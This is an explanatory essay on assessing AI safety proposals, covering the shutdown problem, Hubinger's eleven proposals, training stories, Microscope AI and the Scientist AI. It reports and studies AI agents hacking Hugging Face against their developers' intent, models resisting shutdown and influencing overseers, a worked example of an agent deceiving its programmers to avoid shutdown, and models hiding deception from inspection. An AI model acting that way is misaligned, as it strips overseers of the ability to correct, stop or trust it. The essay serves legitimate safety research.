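# How to assess a proposed AI safety approach when its implementation path is unsettled

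## What is being assessed when the method is still open?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, or in line with what people value. The worry predates the field, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people should be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. The paper also gives a recent example of misalignment, in which AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classed this as a misalignment incident because agents had noted that the attack lay outside what their developers intended and carried on with it.

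An alignment proposal is a plan for preventing this kind of behaviour. Some proposals are training methods already in wide use, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes a model towards the answers that people preferred. Others concern systems that nobody has fully built, such as one in which two AIs debate in front of a human judge, or one with a quantitative safety guarantee.

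Anyone who proposes an AI safety approach claims both that a certain system or property would be good to have and that people can get there from today's AI. Engineers separate these claims even in routine work. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) describes ordinary alignment work as a chain: an ambiguous ideal (a helpful, honest and harmless model), a formal stand-in for it (such as the preferences of human annotators), a training algorithm, a model, and an evaluation. Its experiments compare algorithms only on the step from the formal stand-in to the model, so an algorithm can win even if the stand-in represents the ideal poorly.

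### The terms, and a town that floods

Suppose a river town loses 10 million euros a year to floods, and a councillor proposes a service that would give a month's exact warning of every flood. The warning is the *target*, the system or property that the approach would deliver if it succeeded. The *implementation path* is the set of technical and organisational steps from today's position to the target. In this example, nobody can name the steps because nobody knows how to forecast floods that far ahead.

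The *default outcome* is what would happen if the town did not pursue the idea, which is losses of 10 million a year. The *conditional benefit* is how much better things would be than that if the town reached the target. If warnings would cut the losses to 3 million, the conditional benefit is 7 million a year, regardless of how likely the forecasting is to work. *Feasibility* is the probability that someone finds a working path in time and at an acceptable cost. The month's warning is a good goal, but it has no method and its feasibility is close to zero.

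A rival councillor wants a wall along the town's bank, which any competent builder could finish by spring. The wall would save the town 9 million a year but push the water into the village opposite, which would lose 12 million a year. The method is workable, so feasibility is close to one, but the goal is poor because the conditional benefit is minus 3 million a year.

*Competitiveness* is whether developers can build and use a safe system without falling far behind competitors whose systems are less safe. Builders know how to make houses on stilts that would survive the floods, but if these cost 50% more than ordinary houses, most buyers will choose ordinary ones. Similarly, an AI developer that accepts a slower or weaker system for safety may lose its customers.

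### Four degrees of openness

A method can be "unsettled" in several ways, and each calls for different questions. The examples below all come from work on the shutdown problem, which is how to design capable AI agents that let people switch them off.

| How open the proposal is | Example | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The target is vague | An AI that understands it may be flawed | What observation would show that a system lacks this property? |
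| The target is clear, but nobody knows a method | An agent that obeys its off button and neither guards it nor presses it | Can one agent meet all the conditions, and what would that be worth? |
| Someone has sketched a method, but nobody has tested it | Make shutdown the agent's goal, and useful work the way to earn it | What behaviour would the method reward, and what is the cheapest test that could count against it? |
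| A method works on small systems and may not scale | A training reward that works in grid games of five squares by five | What differs between the small system and the large one? |

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. This target is vague. Ideally, they wrote, such an agent would in some sense understand that it might be flawed, but they were not close to formalising this and were not yet sure what corrigible behaviour entails. The value of such a target is hard to judge because two evaluators may be picturing different systems. Hindsight is another problem. Großmann points out that if nobody fixes the intended behaviour in advance, almost any harmful result can later pass as "unintended". He imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the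 year 2000. It would have counted as aligned by the standards of the time, but a judge who looked only at eventual consequences might reverse that verdict decades later. He proposes judging by targets and knowledge fixed beforehand, as negligence law does.

Soares and colleagues then narrowed the target to a shutdown button and wrote down five conditions. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button. It should have no incentive to prevent the button from being pressed, and no incentive to cause it to be pressed. Any agents it builds should also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal.

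An obvious attempt is to give the agent its normal score if nobody presses the button and a fixed score for shutting down if someone does. Suppose, for example, that the normal score is 10, the shutdown score is 4, and the chance of a press is 50%. An agent that leaves the button alone expects 7 points. If it can give up 1 point of its normal score to deceive its programmers and cut the chance of a press to 10%, it expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5 points. An agent that maximises its score will therefore deceive them. With a shutdown score of 20, leaving the button alone yields 15 points, while giving up 1 point to raise the chance of a press to 90% yields 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9. The agent then has a reason to get people to switch it off, perhaps by doing something alarming. Setting both scores to 10 removes both incentives in this small case, but Soares and colleagues knew of no scoring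 rule that met all five conditions. Failures like these are a reason to lower an estimate of feasibility, but not of conditional benefit.

Once a method has been sketched, there is a mechanism to examine. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose to accept and use the incentive in the 20-point case. The agent's goal is its own shutdown, and it does useful work as a means of getting there. They see this as a tripwire, since an agent that escaped human control would shut itself down instead of going on to do harm. The main objection, which Soares and colleagues had already raised, is that such an agent has reason to manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is not so serious. An experiment would help, but Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that many proposals for shutdown are either hard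 to implement with machine learning or hard to test on today's agents. They name only three exceptions, and shutdown-seeking AI is not one of them.

One of the exceptions is Cullen and colleagues' own method, which is at the last degree of openness. They train agents to have no preference about how long they run before shutdown. An agent plays the same small grid game 32 times, with no memory of earlier rounds. In each round it collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. Its reward is multiplied by a constant (0.9 in the grid games) for each time it has already chosen that run length beyond an even share. The best policy is to pick a run length at random and collect as much as possible within it. Cullen and colleagues score the randomness from 0 (always the same length) to 1 (an even split between two lengths). Agents trained this way scored about 0.75 on grids they had not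 seen in training, and a language model with 3 billion parameters scored about 0.96 on text versions of the game. Conventionally trained agents scored 0.

They also gave the language model 100 scenarios in which it could gain more reward by influencing a human overseer. The conventionally trained version did so 91% of the time and the new version 47%. The drop is large, but choosing at random between two options would give roughly the same 47%, so the figure may reflect the trained randomness more than any disposition to leave overseers alone. An online summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* extends the work to models with 8 billion parameters. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested whether the effect persists in realistic computer tasks, and they concede that instilling it robustly might be as hard as alignment itself.

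### A working method with a disputed goal

Even if the training did scale, it would not follow that anyone should want the resulting agents. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that agents of this kind have a high "safety tax", meaning that they give up a lot of performance for safety. An agent can often do more good in a longer run, and an agent that picks its run length at random gives up that advantage. If a short run offers 2 coins and a long one 100, a conventional agent collects 100, while the randomising agent averages 51, and this gap grows without limit as the difference between the two payoffs grows.

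The published usefulness scores cannot show this loss. Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness as the share of available coins collected *for the run length chosen*, so the agent that averages 51 coins gets a perfect score. They acknowledge that this isn't the ordinary meaning of usefulness, but they chose it because an agent that maximised coins overall would have to prefer longer runs, the preference they want to remove. They also cite a theoretical argument that agents without that preference could be useful in the ordinary sense if they acted as though nothing they did could change their chance of shutdown, but no experiment has tested this yet.

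Whether the tax is justified depends on the default outcome, which Thorstad also disputes. The most detailed study he reviews, by Schlatter and colleagues, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down. Thorstad concludes that one task with nothing at stake gives little support to fears about catastrophe. That seems right, but compliance in a harmless maths exercise is also weak evidence that more capable agents would comply when they had more to lose by stopping.

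### Three decisions

How much this matters depends on what the evaluator has to decide. *Exploring* an idea takes a few people some months, and little is lost if the idea fails, so a large conditional benefit can justify it even when no method is in sight. The shutdown button is an example. The theorems that grew out of the 2015 work all assume an agent that can rank every pair of outcomes. These early negative results helped later researchers decide where to look, and the training method of Cullen and colleagues is an attempt to avoid the theorems by dropping that assumption.

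*Paying for building* uses money, staff and computing power that could go to other proposals, so feasibility and competitiveness matter much more at this stage. On these criteria, the evidence on the randomising agents is mixed. In the grid games, they became useful about as fast as conventional agents. The language model took significantly longer to reach full usefulness, and Cullen and colleagues do not yet know why.

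*Relying* on a proposal means training or releasing a system on the assumption that the method works, so the evidence has to be about that system in the setting where people will use it. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) gives the case of a model that produces correct answers but leaves its users unable to verify them, a problem that a test of truthfulness would miss. Großmann stresses the effect of scale, since a failure rate of one in a million still means 100 failures a day at 100 million daily uses. He also argues that no one can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions, though he grants that narrow objectives are achievable in restricted ones. If he is right, that is a serious objection to blanket reliance but hardly an objection to exploring. Similarly, a 53% success rate in keeping a model from influencing its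 overseer can justify running the next experiment, but it does not justify releasing a system.

### Aligned to what?

Evaluators often mean different things by "aligned", though the examples so far have assumed they don't. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) treats alignment as a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the word should say what is to be aligned and with what. The paper identifies three ideals in the research literature that differ on these two points.

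Under *Task Reliability*, an AI system should behave as its developers intend, and any shortfall in competence counts as misalignment. *Social Judiciousness* concerns AI systems in their actual social setting, where they should not create or worsen undesirable trends. Under *Takeover Avoidance*, very advanced future systems should not have goals whose pursuit would lead them to seize control from people.

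A recommendation system that maximises clicks, as its designers intended, succeeds at Task Reliability but fails at Social Judiciousness if it also makes people addicted or polarised. Work that reduces "hallucinations", the false statements that language models make confidently, is a subtler case. Someone worried about misinformation will welcome this work, but someone worried about takeover may object because they think a model that understands its own situation more accurately is better able to scheme against its overseers. Jha and colleagues argue for this second effect but do not measure it, and they list its size among the questions for future experiments.

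Jha and colleagues accept that some projects, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, serve several ideals at once. But they argue that conflict in even a few cases rules out a single ideal covering everything, and that nobody has yet made a positive case that the ideals mostly agree in practice. Their first point is sound, though how often the ideals conflict is still an open empirical question. Who gets to choose between them is also unsettled, and *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes this side of alignment as comparatively under-theorised.

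An evaluator therefore needs to write down what is to be aligned, and with what, before estimating any benefit. Otherwise, two evaluators could accept every figure from the grid games in the shutdown research and still disagree about whether the proposal would be worth having. In those games, a randomising agent leaves some coins uncollected. An evaluator using Takeover Avoidance would see this as a trade-off for an agent that does not resist being shut down, while one using Task Reliability would see it as a form of misalignment.

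## Which criteria separate the goal from the method?

To judge a goal separately from its method, an evaluator needs criteria that apply to one or the other. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) assesses eleven plans for training safe AI with machine learning against the same four criteria.

Two of the criteria concern safety. *Outer alignment* is about whether people would like the result if a model actually pursued its training objective. *Inner alignment* is about why training would produce a model that pursues this objective. Suppose a company rewards a delivery robot for speed. If a robot that actually pursued speed would knock pedestrians over, the plan fails on outer alignment. If the reward is good but every parcel in training went to a red door, the robot may have learned to look for red doors, which would be a failure of inner alignment.

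The other two criteria concern competitiveness. A proposal has *training competitiveness* if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could train the system without losing that lead. It has *performance competitiveness* if the finished system could do the jobs that people want advanced AI for. Outer alignment and performance competitiveness are therefore criteria for the goal, while inner alignment and training competitiveness are criteria for the method.

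Two of the eleven plans illustrate this separation. Both use *imitative amplification*, in which developers train a model to imitate a human who can consult the model, then repeat this with the improved model. With unlimited data and training, the result would behave like an enormous tree of humans consulting one another. Both plans also have an overseer who looks for deception. One has the overseer inspect the model at intervals, and the other uses the overseer's verdict in training. Hubinger's assessment of outer alignment and performance competitiveness is effectively the same for both plans, because both aim at the same tree of humans. The plans differ on inner alignment. An inspection at intervals may come after the model has learned to hide its deception. Training on the verdict might prevent deception from arising, but it might also produce a model that merely looks safe to the overseer.

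The goal is harder to separate from the method when a plan changes the training objective. A third plan rewards the model for answers that the human approves of, instead of answers that match the human's own. The idealised result then contains models that seek approval and might learn to game it, which changes the verdict on outer alignment. Since Hubinger defines outer alignment by the training objective, an evaluator using this criterion has to count the objective as part of the goal.

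### Safe but no better than the default

Hubinger also considers the proposal to "do nothing". It is safe in that it cannot directly cause a catastrophe, but he rejects it because it leaves the world where it would have been anyway. In this assessment's terms, its feasibility is 100% and its conditional benefit is zero. He wants a proposal to reduce the overall risk, for instance by showing others how to build safe AI, helping with alignment research, or giving its developers a lead decisive enough to reduce the danger from other systems.

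One of Hubinger's eleven plans, *STEM AI*, might do worse than the default outcome. Developers would train a model only on science, engineering and mathematics, so that it knows too little about people to trick them easily. The model might help cure major diseases, but it could not help align other AI systems with people, because its own safety depends on not thinking about people. Hubinger worries that its inventions could make advanced AI much easier to build without making it any easier to align. The conditional benefit could then be negative, even if the model itself never harmed anyone.

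### Training stories

Outer and inner alignment both assume that developers want a model that pursues its training objective, which isn't always true. Developers train language models to predict text, but most of the optimism about these models rests on the hope that they learn something better than a drive to predict accurately. Few people would want a model whose only goal was accurate prediction, even though it would be inner aligned. Hubinger judged that Microscope AI, a plan for a model that pursues no objective, was probably not outer aligned, but that this did not necessarily rule it out. If such a plan can still be acceptable, outer alignment is the wrong criterion for it.

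His later framework, *training stories*, removes the assumption. A training story is an account of how training will go and what kind of model will come out. It has two halves, a training goal and a training rationale, and each half has two parts. A program that recognises cats in photographs is a simple example:

- The *specification* describes how the desired model would work inside. Here, it would recognise cats by the same visual cues that people use.
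- The *desirability* argument explains why any model of this description would be safe and do its job. Visual cues contain no plans or ambitions. The word "any" makes this demanding, since one dangerous model that fits the description is enough to defeat the argument.
- The *constraints* are what every model that comes out of the training must satisfy. It has to label the training photographs correctly and run on the chosen type of network, and the desired model must be able to do both.
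- The *nudges* are reasons to expect the desired model rather than another one that meets the same constraints. An agent with a desire to classify cats would also label the photographs correctly. The developers might argue that visual cues are simpler and that training favours simple solutions.

Researchers have since found that image networks often rely on different cues than people do, so this story is partly false. The error is in the rationale's prediction about the model, and the goal is as desirable as before. Someone could check the story because it included a claim about the inside of the model.

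*How the frame of training stories improves my thinking*, a set of notes on using the framework, lists four questions to ask about any training story. These questions closely match the older criteria.

| What it judges | Criterion of 2020 | Question about a training story |
|---|---|---|
| Target: is it safe? | Outer alignment | *Goal alignment*: would every model that fits the description be good for the world? |
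| Target: is it useful enough? | Performance competitiveness | *Goal competitiveness*: could such a model hold its own against other models? |
| Path: does it lead there? | Inner alignment | *Rationale alignment*: would the training really produce a model that fits the description? |
| Path: is it affordable? | Training competitiveness | *Rationale competitiveness*: could developers carry out the training at an acceptable cost? |

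Outer and inner alignment remain useful terms for plans that do aim at a model that pursues its training objective, because they name two ways such a plan can go wrong.

### Microscope AI under the four questions

The idea of Microscope AI comes from Chris Olah, a researcher in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, an account based on long exchanges with him, illustrates the idea with Google Translate. Anyone can ask the program for a translation, but a microscope would be an interface to all the knowledge of language stored inside it. Similarly, a hospital might train a model to predict which patients recover. Doctors would study how it makes its predictions, learn which factors matter, and decide for themselves what to prescribe.

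The training goal is a model that only predicts, in concepts that people can understand, and that does no *optimisation*, meaning that it never searches for the action that best achieves some end. A model that takes no actions looks safe, so the goal looks promising on alignment, but such a model may not be possible. Hubinger points out that a good model of the world should be able to identify a given person's best move, which seems to require searching for it. The hospital's model might have to work out the best treatment in order to predict what a good doctor will do. There is also a theoretical argument that a perfect predictor would contain deceptive optimisation, though it relies on a limit that no real computer can reach. The goal therefore passes only if someone can explain what separates prediction from optimisation, which Hubinger called an open question.

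Goal competitiveness is the weakest point of microscope AI. People would have to settle for knowledge when a rival offers them an AI that does the work. Hubinger thinks knowledge could be enough for a small number of important decisions, such as a chief executive's, because a human decision-maker adds little to the cost. It would not be enough for work that needs fine motor control, or for large numbers of minor decisions that would be too expensive to leave to people. Olah himself agreed that microscopes were unlikely to be competitive and mostly put his hopes in other uses of interpretability, such as checking a model for faults before release.

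One worry about the path is that training may not produce a pure predictor. A model that learns to predict people who plan and pursue ends may learn to do the same. Developers would use inspection tools to catch this and stop the training. But if they keep discarding models that fail inspection, or train models to pass it, they may end up with one that optimises and hides it. People also have to be able to understand the model's concepts. Olah guesses that concepts become clearer as models approach human ability, then grow alien as models pass it. If he is right, the rationale might hold for a system near human level but fail for the far more capable ones that cause the most concern.

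Training the predictor is the smallest problem, since developers already train powerful ones. Hubinger's example in 2020 was GPT-2, an early language model. Reading out what the predictor has learned could take much more work. Olah believes that people could turn a neural network into code they understand, but the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. Hubinger counts this work as part of training. It seems more natural to count it against the goal, because people would have to do it whenever they used the microscope. Either way, an evaluator should count it only once.

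Better inspection tools would help with several of these problems by making it easier to catch hidden optimisation and extract stored knowledge. Even with them, a microscope AI still wouldn't act as an agent. Progress in interpretability is therefore a reason to raise the estimate of feasibility, but it does little to settle whether enough people would choose a microscope over an agent.

### A goal too vague to assess

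Another of the eleven plans combines reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding what it does, with the same kind of inspection tools. Developers would place many AI agents in an environment that rewards cooperation, honesty and acceptance of correction, hoping to imitate the conditions that made humans cooperative. They would inspect the agents for deception before release.

A training goal for this plan is hard to write. "An agent that cooperates" describes behaviour, and different kinds of agent could show that behaviour in training. One might follow instructions because it accepts human correction. Another might follow them because it expects to gain resources by doing so, and would stop when it no longer expected that. Hubinger adds that the agents might learn to cooperate with each other and still treat humans as people might treat aliens. Nobody has specified an inner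 mechanism that would make the cooperation hold outside the training environment. Without that specification, there is no way to check whether every model that fits it would be safe.

The right entry for goal alignment here is "not assessed", not "low". Rewards for cooperation may still be useful in some better plan. An evaluator can also partly assess the cost without knowing the goal, since Hubinger expects training in a complicated simulated world to be considerably more expensive than training a language model, at least if simpler training would be powerful enough.

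### What the framework leaves out

Training stories apply only to systems that developers train, and only where someone can say how the finished model would work inside. They do not cover planning programs that engineers write by hand, or plans that seek confidence without explaining the mechanism, for example by testing behaviour alone. They also do not cover international agreements or campaigns to delay dangerous AI, though both could reduce the risk. The randomising agents from the shutdown research are a borderline case, because Cullen and colleagues define and score them by their choices. A full training story would also have to explain what produces those choices.

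Another worry is that training stories make self-deception easier. A developer who has to state a training objective can see that it differs from what people value, but one who tells a training story can simply write that the model will do what everyone meant. One reply is that researchers already deceive themselves this way, and a written story at least lets others see the wishful step. This seems right when critics read the story and try to break it, for example with failure stories, but much less so when only its author reads it.

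The framework also calls for a complete plan, from the first training run to the safe model, but few proposals cover all of that. Someone who develops inspection tools, for example, is working on one step that many plans might need.

### Judging one step of a plan

For such cases, *How the frame of training stories improves my thinking* suggests asking for the best complete story that needs the step, then whether the story would work without it. A step is more promising if many stories include it, or if the highest-ranked stories do. These signs can conflict. Suppose four plans each need step K and together have a 4% chance that at least one succeeds, while a fifth plan needs step Q and has a 10% chance. K appears in more plans, but if nobody solves it, the chance that some plan succeeds falls by at most 4 percentage points, compared with at least 6 if nobody solves Q. The number of plans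 is therefore a poor guide unless the evaluator also considers how good they are. Research on a step can be useful even if it fails, since people would know to stop working on all four plans if K were proved impossible.

*Contribution stories* turn this into a fuller assessment of partial research. They cover how the research would help a complete plan, whether it has to start now, whether the final system's safety depends on it, and how much of its value would survive a change of plan. They also cover whether the research would increase risk by speeding up AI development in general.

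Inspection tools do well on the first set of questions. Nearly every plan could use them to check what training has produced, and researchers have to build simple tools before advanced ones, which is a reason to start early. But developers could also use these tools to improve any model, safe or unsafe. Olah accepts that this is a real drawback but expects the benefits to outweigh it, according to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*.

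AI that defers to people because it is uncertain about what they want does less well. Its deference seems to break down once it has learned enough about them, and several other plans do not need this approach. This judgement is based on the approach's role in the plans proposed so far, so a new plan could change it.

That dependence on existing plans is a weakness of the whole method. AI alignment has no settled paradigm, and some researchers would rather choose work that looks useful whatever the eventual plan is. *How the frame of training stories improves my thinking* raises this objection but argues that it is not very convincing, because comparing many stories may be a good way to find such work.

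### Would the target last?

Sociologists have a similar problem when they assess plans for a different kind of society. Wright (2006), in *Compass Points*, set out three tests for alternatives to capitalism: desirability, viability and achievability. He also explained them briefly in the discussion following Harry (2007), *Erik Wright on Envisioning Real Utopias*. Desirability covers everything that would make an alternative good or bad, apart from whether it would work. Viability is whether it would work and could be sustained. Achievability is whether political forces exist that could bring it about.

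Desirability applies to the target, and achievability applies to the path. Between them is viability, which is whether the target, once reached, would keep providing the benefits that made it attractive. Wright's example is central planning. Socialists expected a planned economy to improve people's lives, but its unintended consequences defeated that purpose. He describes the criteria as a hierarchy in which only some desirable alternatives are viable and only some viable ones are achievable. His own example complicates this, because governments did put central planning into practice. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a highly achievable target is also viable.

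*Transforming Capitalism through Real Utopias* (Wright, 2012) discusses the economist Friedrich Hayek's criticism of radical reform. Hayek argued in effect that deliberate social change usually does more unintended harm than unintended good, and that larger changes do more harm. Wright disagrees with this pessimism but thinks history offers too many examples to dismiss it. He wants any proposed alternative to deal with its own possible "self-destructive dynamics".

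The four questions about training stories only partly cover viability. Goal competitiveness covers one part, because people may abandon a safe system that performs poorly. But a system can also change, or create something that lacks its safe properties. Hubinger notes that a STEM AI that thinks only about science might build another model that thinks about people. For a similar reason, Soares and colleagues required that any agents built by a corrigible agent also obey shutdown commands.

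How long the target has to last depends on its purpose. A company with a working microscope will be under pressure to connect it to something that acts if its rivals sell agents. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* suggests that a group with a strong lead and very good interpretability tools could resist that pressure for quite some time, perhaps long enough to learn how to align agents. On that plan, the microscope needs to be viable only for as long as the research takes. Wright thinks unconditional basic income might work in a country with a strong work ethic and sense of collective duty but not in a highly individualistic consumer society. Similarly, a microscope could be viable for a company far ahead of its rivals but not for one in a close race.

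Wright gives two reasons to study an alternative's viability before anyone knows whether it is achievable. First, if circumstances change and make new things possible, people who have done the work will be ready to act. Second, what people believe to be possible in social matters affects what is possible, whereas beliefs about the speed of light don't affect how fast anything can travel. The first reason applies to AI without much difficulty, but the second applies only to some questions. If enough researchers and customers came to think that microscopes were a workable alternative to agents, microscopes might become more competitive, and Olah had not given up hope of such a shift among researchers. Whether training produces a pure predictor is more like the speed of light, because belief in the plan won't change what the network learns.

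## How can benefits be judged by supposing success?

To judge a conditional benefit, an evaluator supposes that the method has worked and asks what would then be different. It is easy to assume too much at this point, so it helps to go through five steps:

1. State the target so that it is not safe by definition.
2. Ask whether every system that fits the description would be safe, not only the intended one.
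3. Compare the result with the default outcome, including what others would build in the meantime.
4. Ask which risks would remain even after full success.
5. Count the costs and side effects, including faster growth of dangerous capabilities.

The "Scientist AI" is a useful test case because its designers have described the intended system in detail but have not settled how to build it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act on their own to reach goals. A Scientist AI would only explain and predict. Its world model would generate theories that explain the available data, and its inference machine would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. If a doctor asked whether a drug would help a patient, the system might return "70%" with its reasons, but it would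 not order the drug.

### A target that could turn out to be unsafe

Someone who claims "Our approach yields an aligned AI" promises everything, and no evidence can count against the claim. If the finished system did harm, its makers could reply that it wasn't aligned and so wasn't what they had promised. A councillor in the town that floods could do the same by proposing "a wall that harms nobody". The assessment would then leave out the village across the river, even though the floodwater would still reach it.

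The word "non-agentic" can work in the same way. If a Scientist AI is by definition a predictor without goals, then a predictor that developed goals was never a Scientist AI, and the proposal can't fail. It is better to describe the system by features that someone could check before knowing whether it is safe:

- It answers each question with a probability and keeps no memory of earlier questions.
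- Its training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards it for what happens after people read its answers.
- It treats "someone wrote that X" and "X is true" as separate statements. The first is an observation, and the second is something to infer.

The later paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines danger separately from the design. Designers name a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, with a safety check in place, raises the probability of that event by more than a set limit compared with giving no answers. A predictor could come out of the prescribed training and still be dangerous, so the claim that it is safe is not true by definition.

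Someone still has to specify the harmful event. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that defining harm well enough to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They reply that their definition need not be perfect, because it affects only the safety check and their analysis. This seems right for the predictor, which has no reason to exploit gaps in the definition if it has no goals. The reply is less reassuring when the check has to stop an agent, which may well have a reason to exploit them.

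### Success has degrees

Even a well-stated target can be reached more or less fully. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith breaks a safety goal into six components, and an evaluator can set each of them low or high. For a Scientist AI, the settings might look like this:

| Component | What it covers | A modest success | An ambitious success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the AI is able to do | Forecasts in one branch of medicine | Better forecasts than people can make in any field |
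| Safety | What the AI must not do | It never tries to seize control | It also never helps anyone else do so |
| Elicitation | What useful work people can get from it | Answers to narrow questions | Most of the benefits of superintelligent AI |
| Competitiveness | How it compares with less safe methods | A few careful users accept the cost | Companies prefer it to agents |
| Verification | How sure people are that it meets these goals | Tests have found no fault | A strong argument rules the fault out |
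| Scaling | How sure people are that the method would work on more capable models | It should work for the next model | It should work for all later models |

Two evaluators who "suppose success" may therefore suppose very different things. Carlsmith's standard is in the middle. He would accept an AI that doesn't share human values if people could prevent a takeover and still get the main benefits, and he doesn't require an AI that people would trust with unlimited power.

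He also distinguishes solving the alignment problem from avoiding it. People avoid it as long as nobody builds the superintelligent agents that cause the worry, but they then have to ask whether someone eventually will. A Scientist AI would help people avoid the problem if it were used only for research, but it would be part of an attempt to solve the problem if it were used as a check on agents.

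### Would every such predictor be safe?

An accurate predictor can still be unsafe. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions. It could do this by making the world more predictable, which might be very bad for the people in it. Their design therefore trains the model on fixed data, so that it can improve its score only by changing its internal parameters.

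Forecasts that make themselves true are a harder case. For example, a bank may be sound unless its customers panic. If the predictor announces a 5% chance of collapse, customers stay calm and the forecast is correct. If it announces 90%, they withdraw their money and that forecast is correct too. Accuracy alone doesn't settle which forecast to give, so the predictor has some freedom to steer events. The 2025 proposal is to ask the predictor what would happen if nobody saw its answer. In the 2026 version, separate code chooses the forecast by rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one that leads to less harm.

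Any answer also satisfies the training objective when a question's premise is impossible. The probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B, which is zero divided by zero if B is impossible. Bengio and colleagues propose that the system reject such questions, along with those whose premises are extremely unlikely.

These repairs narrow the description, but training might still produce a model with hidden goals. The reply in 2025 was that the system favours short theories. Every extra bit in a theory halves its prior probability, so adding 10 bits of hidden instructions makes it 1,024 times less likely. Plotting would also use computing power that the model needs for accurate predictions. However, the calculation assumes that the hidden agenda is added to an otherwise equally good theory. If a theory with an agent in it explained the data more briefly,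 the same rule would favour it. Bengio and colleagues say that this threat needs more research.

The 2026 paper relies on a different argument. It allows that some possible predictors are dangerous and argues that training is very unlikely to produce one. The main theorem is short:

*chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R*

All possible predictors can be sorted into groups whose members score about equally well on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the bound is 100%, so it rules nothing out.

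The proof takes only a few lines once we assume that C has a limit, so the dispute is over whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, and so does not directly push it towards dangerous ones. They expect R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a safety check on a mental-health chatbot would have to pass 100 harmful messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10^−20,000.

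This figure is meant only to give a sense of scale, and it is doubtful that the errors are independent. A single blind spot, such as underrating the harm in any message that sounds caring, could cause all 10,000 errors at once. If one predictor in 10,000 had that blind spot, R would be at least one in 10,000. According to an appendix to the paper, dangerous predictors can stop being rare if harmful errors barely affect the training objective. No one can compute C or R directly. Experimenters could show that R is not small by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them would not prove that R is small.

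Another objection is that a model may know things it doesn't report. Researchers call the task of getting this information out *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that people could trust a confident answer from his system, which might withhold knowledge but would not lie. In the design, the model writes out the assumptions behind a careful forecast in ordinary language and estimates the probability of each. Training penalises reasons that don't support the conclusion. The 2026 paper grants that knowledge the model can't put into words could stay hidden, but argues that it would be dangerous only if it led to the same coordinated errors as before. This reply therefore also depends on C and R being small.

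The answer to the second step is therefore a qualified "no". Some predictors that fit the description would be dangerous, but they would be rare if certain untested assumptions hold.

### If others build agents anyway

Each use of a Scientist AI needs to be compared with the default outcome, in which powerful AI still gets built. Bengio and colleagues expect profit and national security to keep companies and states racing towards agents. In April 2026, Bengio told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that it was absurd to race to have untrustworthy models design their own successors, as the leading companies were trying to do.

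As a research tool, the system would propose experiments for people to carry out. Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely. If both give an experiment a 50% chance of success, its result won't help researchers tell which theory is right. If one gives it a 90% chance and the other 10%, the result will remove, on average, about 53% of the uncertainty about which is right. The system would look for experiments like the second, and a safety check would reject dangerous ones.

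The benefit of a cure found with the Scientist AI depends on whether, and when, agents would have found it. If agents would have found the same cure a year later, the benefit is having it a year earlier, plus any risk avoided by not using agents to find it. The avoided risk counts only if people use the Scientist AI instead of agents. A laboratory that uses both gets the extra discoveries but still runs the risk from agents.

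The comparison looks better for research on AI safety. Bengio and colleagues want to use the system to find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent and, if so, how. An untrusted agent might answer with code that contains a hidden back door. Advice from a trustworthy predictor would be much more useful, provided it came before others had built superintelligent agents.

As a check on agents, the Scientist AI would review each action before the agent took it. Suppose an agent proposes to delete old backups, and the rule "do not damage the customer's property" may or may not cover them. The system would estimate the chance that the deletion breaks the rule under at least one plausible reading, and block it if that chance was above a set limit. This use has value because others build agents, but it protects people only from agents whose developers install the check. As an invented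 example, say agents create a 10% risk of catastrophe and the check halves the risk from any agent that has it. If the developers who install it account for 40% of the risk, the total falls to 8%, compared with 5% if all developers installed it.

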